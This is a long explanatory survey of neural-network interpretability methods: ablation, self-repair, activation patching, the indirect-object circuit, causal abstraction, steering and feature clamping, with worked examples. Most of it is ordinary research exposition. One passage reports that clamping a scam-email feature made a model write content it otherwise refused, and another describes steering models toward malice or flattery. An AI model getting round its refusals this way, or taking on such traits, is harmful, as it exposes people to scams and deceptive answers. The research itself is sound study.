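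In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had almost no effect. In a network for small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Selective units were not more important in the ImageNet network either. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, concludes that "cat neurons", which respond mainly to images of cats, are no more important than confusing neurons, whose activity is hard to interpret.

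The result is a reason not to study only the units that are easy to describe. But it covers only selectivity for whole classes. A unit that detects one texture found on many kinds of object would get a low score despite having a clear role, and Morcos and colleagues say they did not test that kind of selectivity.

They also removed units cumulatively, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. Networks that had memorized images with shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on identical, correctly labelled data, the five most accurate on new images withstood more removals than the five least accurate. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under this curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Researchers can thus use ablation to learn about a network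 as a whole, even when it tells them little about any single unit.

### Blinding a game-playing agent

An ablation is more convincing when the researcher predicts beforehand what will fail. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this with a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. In the third convolutional layer, they had found directions that seemed to detect particular objects. To remove a direction v from an activation a, one computes

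a′ = a − ((a·v)/(v·v))·v,

where a·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result has no component along v. Hilton and colleagues built this step into the weights of the following layer, so it applied to every frame of the game. The directions turned out to lie close to single units, which makes the edit nearly the same as setting one unit to zero.

They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. These are the percentages of levels it failed, by cause:

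| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures that the researchers had predicted. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, but enemies in the game can turn around, so the agent may have failed to see some of them earlier, when they were moving left. General damage to the network would have raised the other columns too, but those columns didn't rise.

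The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them. If that failure rate represents complete blindness, the edit took the agent about 39 percent of the way there from its normal failure rate. Repeating the procedure raised this to only about 50 percent before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The direction they found did detect buzzsaws, but without the comparison with invisible buzzsaws, they could easily have mistaken it for the only detector.

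### Single weights that can wreck a language model

At the other extreme, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can leave a language model unable to produce meaningful text. They call such a weight a super weight and found at most six in any model they examined. Removing one can raise perplexity about a thousandfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it equals N for a model that spreads its probability evenly over N tokens. Llama-7B has one super weight among its roughly seven billion weights. According to Apple's summary of the work, *The Super Weight*, removing it does far more harm than removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

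Later studies found similar weak points in larger parts. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin et al. (2026) destroyed language ability by masking between three and ten units. Nearly all of these units were in the step where an MLP writes its result to the residual stream, and Qin et al. connect them with super weights. Some models have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which it calls super experts, made the model's output repetitive and uninformative.

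These results show that a model can depend on one number, but they show little about what that number does. An ablation that ruins every task at once can't connect the removed part with any particular task. A weight the model depends on is also not necessarily a good place to teach the model something new. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) trained between 100 and 8,192 such weights while keeping all others fixed, and, as the title indicates, the approach failed.

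### When other parts seem to compensate

Ablating part of a transformer often does less damage than the part's own contribution would suggest. The final residual stream is the sum of the layers' outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each output adds by itself to the answer's logit. They call this the layer's direct effect. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

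McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers and prompts. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time by resampling. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than in the ordinary run. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70 percent of the loss from ablation.

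Earlier researchers suspected that this effect, called self-repair, came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. It is still unclear why self-repair develops, since a model never loses a layer in ordinary use and would seem to gain nothing from a backup.

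Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, ablating single attention heads in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

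Part of this compensation comes from LayerNorm, or its simpler form RMSNorm, which researchers often ignore. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the network computes the logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but it also shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number. If this scales everything up by 2 percent, the logit becomes 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 without any later unit responding to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

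Rushing and Nanda attribute another part to erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. For example, one component might add 1 to a logit, and a later one might read the first one's output and add −0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, which counts as 0.7 of self-repair under the definition above. They found individual MLP units that behave like the later component. In Llama-7B, the most active of these offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the units differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

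### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one, and that it resembles the erasure example. In their account, the later parts oppose the earlier part all the time, in proportion to its signal, rather than reacting to damage, and an ablation only makes this opposition visible.

To test the idea, the researchers needed to vary the signal gradually. They had four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 per model. They measured the verdict's margin as the average logit of words for the right answer minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. In each model they identified a core of one or two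 MLP units that strongly supported the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

Let a be a core unit's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, holding the unit at the value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 is the unit's ordinary activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the unit no longer distinguishes the two statements. Suppose a unit has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4 and Δ is −4. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of 2·4/(−4) = −2, which replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" twice as strong as the partner's. On the false statement Δ is +4, so zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which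 doubles the signal it was meant to remove. If the values had been 5 and 4, the doses would have been −9 and +9. Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of 0 on average but still misses it for individual pairs, and with resampling the dose depends on the random draw.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other directions responded, many of them single units. They held the core at a chosen dose, replaced the activation of a later direction r with its value on the partner statement under the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is E, the direction's contribution to the verdict. A negative E means that the direction was working against the verdict. They found that, for doses between −1 and +1, E lies close to a straight line:

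E = own + γλ

Here *own* is the contribution at dose 0, and the slope γ (gamma) measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through r. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope a counterweight. For example, a counterweight with *own* = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 in the intact model (dose +1), +0.5 at dose 0 and +1.5 at dose −1. Someone who compared only the intact run with one ablated run would see the direction switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might call it a backup, though the same formula applies at every dose.

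The researchers used only the weights to choose directions for this test, taking those that raise or lower the logits of words for truth or falsity. The core can affect 81 of these directions. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The high share of counterweights depends on how the directions were chosen, so it may not hold elsewhere.

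Many counterweights had a negative E in the intact model, before any change to the core, which is direct evidence that the opposition exists beforehand. One in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the dose fell. The straight line is evidence against a backup that switches on when the core fails, because the line for such a backup would stay level until some threshold and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. The slope tended to be steeper when the core's output weights more closely matched a direction's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

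The account would explain why earlier measurements were so noisy, since ordinary ablations give every prompt a different dose. It would not explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of judgment, read from a single token, and a circuit in GPT-2 small that picks out a name. In that circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the law, all as counterweights. They did not repeat the experiment on the ordinary text where Rushing and Nanda found most of the noise. The response also levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the line no longer holds there, and many zero ablations fall in that range. Five doses can show that a response is smooth, but they can't prove that it is exactly straight. Rescaling by RMSNorm accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures may not conflict, because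 swapping a signal need not shrink the stream as removing it does.

### Reading a null result

If an ablation changes nothing, the simplest explanation is that the network doesn't use the part for these inputs. But in the small network, h2 looks useless if a researcher sets it to zero and tests only the first three inputs. A part can also have opposite effects on different inputs, which cancel in the average. Researchers should therefore look at individual results and try more than one replacement value.

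Copies are harder to detect. Let h3 again be a copy of h2, but let the output be

y = h1 − 2·max(h2, h3).

Setting h2 or h3 alone to zero changes no output, but setting both to zero changes the output for (1,1) from 0 to 2. A researcher who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network needs one of them. Morcos and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with such copies in networks trained with dropout. These networks lost little accuracy until the researchers had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had switched off during training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell quickly in the networks that had memorized shuffled labels.

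Researchers can detect whether later parts of a network offset the loss of an ablated part by comparing the total effect of the ablation with the direct effect. To measure the direct effect, they ablate the part while holding everything after it at the values from the ordinary run. In the erasure example, the logit then falls by 1, which is what the part added to the answer in the intact model, instead of by 0.3, the total effect of removing it. McGrath and colleagues warn that networks may best withstand the loss of their more important parts, in which case a ranking by total effect would put some of those parts too low. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they stand out anyway.

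These checks can't practically rule out every backup. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP units, which form about 680 million pairs, and even testing every pair could miss a function that has three copies. Researchers therefore test the combinations they have some reason to suspect, and how much a null result shows depends on how well they chose them.

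## What does swapping activity between two runs show?

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Ablation is meant to remove everything a part contributes, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two inputs. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations also reflect that the text is in English and that it gives a location. An ablation that disturbs either of these may change the answer. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence would instead show where the model represents the language.

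### The procedure

1. Choose two inputs that are as similar as possible except in the respect under study. They should have the same number of tokens, so that the positions match.
2. Run the network on the first input, the source, and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second input, the destination, and record the output.
4. Run it on the destination again, but replace one activation with its saved value from the source.
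5. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the source run.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other part of interest.

For the landmarks, a common metric is the logit difference:

LD = logit("Rome") − logit("Paris")

It is 0 when the model gives both words the same probability, and each increase of 1 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. Researchers often convert the result into a share of the distance between the two runs:

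share = (LD patched − LD destination) / (LD source − LD destination)

A share of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a share of 1 means the logit difference is the same as in the source run.

In the small network, the output y can serve as the metric. With (1,1) as the source and (0,1) as the destination, the results are:

| Taken from the run on (1,1) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
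| h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only inserting both units together gives the source's output of 0. Inserting h2 alone moves the output twice as far as it should (a share of 2), and inserting h1 alone moves it the wrong way (a share of −1). Each single swap also creates a pair of activations that none of the four inputs produces, although each activation is normal by itself.

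Cirillo and colleagues point out that every swap needs its own run. A sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts, so researchers who study larger models often approximate the results with gradients.

### Sufficient or necessary

Researchers usually call the run that shows the behaviour under study "clean" and the other one "corrupted". If they insert a clean activation into the corrupted run and the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. If they insert a corrupted activation into the clean run and the behaviour disappears, the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two can give very different results.

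In the small network, let (1,1) be the clean input. Inserting h2 from (0,1) changes y from 0 to 2, and inserting h1 changes it to −1. Each unit is therefore necessary for the output of 0, though the table above shows that neither is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda generalize this with two imaginary circuits in which a part C combines the signals of A and B:

| Circuit | Parts that restore the behaviour when clean | Parts that break the behaviour when corrupted |
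|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B, C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B, C | C |

Ablation tends to miss copies, as in the second circuit, where y = h1 − 2·max(h2, h3). Removing h2 or h3 alone changed nothing. But inserting either one's value from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,1) changes y from 1 to −1, so swapping in this direction reveals both copies.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for people outside the field, explains that if putting a clean activation into the corrupted run doesn't change the output, the relevant information was elsewhere. The first circuit is an exception, because restoring A alone has no effect even though A carries half of what C needs.

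A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because later activations depend partly on earlier ones. Cirillo and colleagues ran an audio classifier on a recording of rain and inserted the first MLP's output from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. This raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. Inserting the second or third MLP's output had the same effect on the prediction, so any one of the three outputs is sufficient, but this doesn't show that the three MLPs perform the same computation.

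### Origins in causal mediation

The method comes from medical statistics. A drug may cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which affects their health. Causal mediation analysis separates this indirect effect from the drug's direct one. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a network's units and attention heads as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. They could run the same sentence with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient with and without the drug.

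Researchers studied gender bias in GPT-2 by swapping activity between two runs. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure a unit's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the unit to the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the text to "man" but held the unit at its value for "nurse".

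They also swapped attention weights, using sentences in which "she" could refer to a nurse or a farmer. Swapping the weights of ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of swapping them all. In the same year, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts applied similar swaps to networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers still use their term, "interchange intervention", alongside "activation patching".

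### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known result of patching, a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "After Mary and John went to the school, John gave a ring to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and one way to find it is to discard the name that appears twice and output the other.

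Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. For the corrupted runs, they kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

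Ordinary patching can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through later heads, because everything after the swap responds to it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the connection from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the version with three names, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's activation from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original values, let the MLPs recompute, and save the value that the receiver would have had.
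3. Run the original sentence once more, giving the receiver that saved value and letting everything after it respond.

The fall in the logit difference measures how important the connection is. Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Three heads near the end of the model strongly favoured the right name. These "name movers" attended mainly to that name and appeared to copy it. The weights supported this: when the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five highest logits over 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. They then searched for the heads that determine where the name movers attend, and for the heads that those depend on. In the end they had 26 heads in seven classes:

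| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name movers from attending to "John" |
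| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads compensated. This was an early example of the self-repair that later researchers measured in larger models.

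Patching also helped them work out what a class of heads passes on. The S (for "subject") in S-inhibition stands for the repeated name. These heads could convey which name it is or where it first occurred, and an ablation would remove both signals at once. The researchers therefore wrote sentences in which only one of the two had changed, and inserted the S-inhibition heads' activations from those. With an unrelated name in the same position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong answer. With both reversed it was −3.16. A simple sum fits all their combinations with an average error of 7 percent of the original difference:

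LD ≈ 2.31·position + 0.99·name

Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The position signal matters more than the name signal.

### How complete is the circuit?

In one of three tests of the circuit, called faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on the three-name sentences. The remaining heads still produced 87 percent of the model's logit difference. However, a circuit can pass this test while leaving out heads that matter. If a model has two parallel paths to the answer, either one would pass by itself, and a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads scored about as well.

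The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. The score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K, because the circuit and the model should suffer equally from the same loss. It was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class. But when they built K head by head to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the model can use, and the sets that revealed this mixed heads from different classes in no obvious pattern.

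The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads they could remove first, so that removing that head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value.

The circuit also led to the correct prediction that, if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Without an extra sentence, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 0.7 percent of the time. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised this to 23.4 percent, while with an extra sentence about John it was 0.4 percent. But the explanation covers only attention heads, which leaves a large gap. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and Wang and colleagues did not study what those contribute.

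Researchers still use the task to try out new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, about a fifth of the paper's set. The circuit's fame is a problem when researchers use it to evaluate AI agents that run interpretability experiments, because an agent that seems to rediscover the circuit may just be repeating what it learned in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists head numbers, citing published work and tutorials. The answer credits Anthropic, although most of the researchers worked at Redwood Research.

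### Testing a whole explanation

Faithfulness tests show whether a set of heads is enough, but not whether each head does what the researchers think it does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger and colleagues, uses patching to test this. The researcher writes down the supposed algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then sets a variable to the value it would have for another input and replaces the matching part's activation with its activation on that input. If the algorithm and the network give the same output for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Otherwise, the share of swaps on which they agree, called interchange intervention accuracy, measures how closely the algorithm matches the network.

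A plausible account of the small network is that h1 detects whether at least one input is on, h2 detects whether both are, and the output is 1 if the first is true and the second is false, and 0 otherwise. This gives the right output for all four inputs. But when the value of h2 from the run on (1,1) replaces its value in the run on (0,1), the account predicts 0 and the network produces −1. There are 16 ways to choose a source and a destination, counting each input paired with itself, and two units to swap, which makes 32 tests. The account predicts the network's output in only 20 of them. A revised account, in which h1 counts how many inputs are on and the output is this count minus 2 if h2 detects that both are on, predicts it in all 32.

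*Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the idea to variables spread over several units, which researchers swap along directions. Such swaps can produce effects through pathways that the network does not normally use. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training objective, so that a network learns to match a chosen algorithm. *CAuSE* (2025) uses a similar objective to explain, in words, the decisions of classifiers that take more than one kind of input. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) uses patching to check a proposed structure for how models recall facts.

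Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced another test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. Geiger's test makes swaps that should change the output in a predicted way, whereas causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that should not matter if the explanation is right, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the first account of h1 were right, its activations for (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) would be interchangeable, since at least one input is on in each. Replacing each activation with one of the three at random gives the correct output two times out of three for (0,1) and (1,0), but one time out of three for (1,1). The activation for (0,0) has no substitute, so its output stays correct. On average, a third of the outputs are wrong, so the explanation fails. An explanation that treats every activation as unique would allow no swaps and pass automatically, so a high score is strong evidence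 only if the explanation allowed many swaps.

### The choice of corruption and metric

Patching can reveal only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two inputs. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find where the model distinguishes the two people, but not the parts that make it answer with a country, since both prompts call for one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows the effect of this limit on the indirect-object task. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" revealed only one of the three name movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every variant of the method.

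Causal tracing, which researchers used to locate facts before editing them, corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was two to five times lower with swapped words and hardly stood out. The original causal tracing experiments had also restored several neighbouring layers at once, which typically gave a peak at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

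Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and found some evidence for this in the indirect-object circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the names were swapped, they attended to the other name in the same way, as they should. With noise, their attention was split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only 0.49 of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are false.

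Measuring a patch's effect by probability can hide parts of the network that work against the right answer. In the runs with swapped names, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, which was below Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of 0.027. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed both heads. Probabilities also exaggerate some effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Researchers still use probabilities. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) measures a patch's effect by adding up the probabilities of continuations that fit each reading of an idiom.

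The logit difference can mislead too. A corrupted model often gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that only damages the model and evens out its predictions will raise the difference without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics. They advise against measures such as accuracy when searching for a circuit, because most parts contribute too little to change the final answer on their own.

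Two earlier conclusions about the small network are reversed if a researcher records only whether y is above 0.5 (yes) or not (no). Inserting h2 from (1,1) into the run on (0,1) now changes the answer from yes to no, the source's answer, so h2 alone seems to carry the answer. The mistaken account, in which h1 only detects whether at least one input is on, now passes all 32 interchange tests, because an output of 2 counts as yes and outputs of −1 and −2 count as no.

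## What does forcing a unit on show?

In a patching experiment, the inserted value comes from another run. Researchers can also force a unit to take a value they choose, even on inputs that would normally leave it at zero. For example, if a unit is active wherever a picture contains a tree, they can turn it on where there is no tree and see whether one appears.

### Clamping, steering and clamped features

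Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value for every input. In the small network, clamping h2 at 1 makes y = h1 − 2, so the four outputs become −2, −1, −1 and 0. Only the input (1,1) keeps its usual output, because h2 is already 1 there.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a layer's activations:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the layer's list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers usually obtain v by recording the layer for two sets of inputs that differ in one property and subtracting the means:

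v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

For the property "both inputs on", the small network's activations are (2, 1) when the property holds and (1, 0) when exactly one input is on, so v = (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1).

A third method clamps a feature that a sparse autoencoder has learned. If the feature has the value f on the current input and the direction d, holding it at c means computing

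h′ = h + (c − f)·d

Everything else in the activation stays as it was, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Two features are enough to describe the small network's middle layer exactly. "At least one input on" has the value h1 − h2 and the direction (1, 0), and "both inputs on" has the value h2 and the direction (1, 1). The three methods give these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | y, intact | h2 clamped at 1 | v added with α = 1 | "Both on" feature clamped at 1 |
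|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Adding v to the activations for (0,1) produces exactly the activations for (1,1), and therefore the same output, 0. Clamping h2 alone overshoots to −1, as patching it did. But steering adds v whatever the activations already are, so it pushes the activations for (1,1) to (3, 2) and makes the output wrong. Clamping the feature avoids this problem, but all three methods give (0,0) a negative output.

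### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. This kind of network processes text one step at a time and carries the values of its units from each step to the next. The training included no labels for which reviews were favourable. Yet a threshold on one unit's final value correctly sorted 92.30 percent of a set of film reviews into positive and negative, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

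After recording the unit, Radford and colleagues held it at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 the network produced praise for hammocks and trousers, and at −1 it produced complaints about broken goods and wasted money. The evidence is a page of random samples, with no count of how many had the expected tone. Some of the negative reviews still contain praise, including one that begins "Great little item" before it turns to the faults. The unit strongly influences the tone of a review, but it doesn't determine the tone of every sentence.

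### Drawing trees and doors

Pictures make such effects easier to measure. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators trained on scenes such as churches and living rooms. They first used the IoU score to find units whose active regions matched an object in the generated image. Such a match could be a coincidence of location, so they also forced sets of units on, at a fixed value for each kind of object, and off, at zero. A separate program marked the trees in both versions. The average causal effect of the units on trees is

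effect = (average tree area, units on) − (average tree area, units off),

which they scaled by how common trees are, so that they could compare rare and common objects.

Objects tended to depend on several units at once, and a layer with 512 units has far too many subsets to try. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a setting between 0 (leave alone) and 1 (force fully), and adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, with a penalty for raising many of them. When they switched off more and more of the units with the highest settings, the trees became fewer and smaller while the buildings stayed. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which continues this work, reports that the generator also filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

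The later experiments also forced on the 20 units that best matched doors, at one chosen place in a church scene. This easily added a door to a building, especially on top of a window, but almost never added one in a tree or the sky. The later layers evidently combine the door units with what surrounds them, so the effect of forcing them on depends on the place, and testing only the sky would have wrongly suggested that they do nothing.

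### Features and traits in language models

The best-known clamped feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the model, the largest with about 34 million features. The bridge feature was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When they clamped the feature at ten times its highest recorded value and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a similarly clamped version of the model for a day.

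Some other examples reveal more about the computation. Clamping a feature for code errors to a high value made the model predict an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to a negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the fault. Forcing on a feature for scam emails made the model write one, which it otherwise refused to do. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how many of the millions of features would work as well.

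Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), started instead from a trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to invent facts. They had a language model write pairs of opposing instructions for each trait, for example to be malicious or to be helpful, along with questions likely to bring it out. They computed the trait's direction by subtracting the mean activations during answers without the trait from the mean during answers with it. Adding this direction to the activations of two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, made their answers show the trait. Subtracting it from models that had picked up the trait in further training reduced the trait, but also lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the direction *during* that training also limited the trait, and lowered the scores less. The added direction already supplied the trait, so training probably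 changed the weights less to produce it.

### How strong is too strong?

The same α can make a small change in one layer and an overwhelming one in another. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that the length of concept directions in Gemma-3-27B grows about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. Its experiments therefore set the strength relative to the activation's length, so a strength of 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation. Even then, two vectors of equal length can have very different effects.

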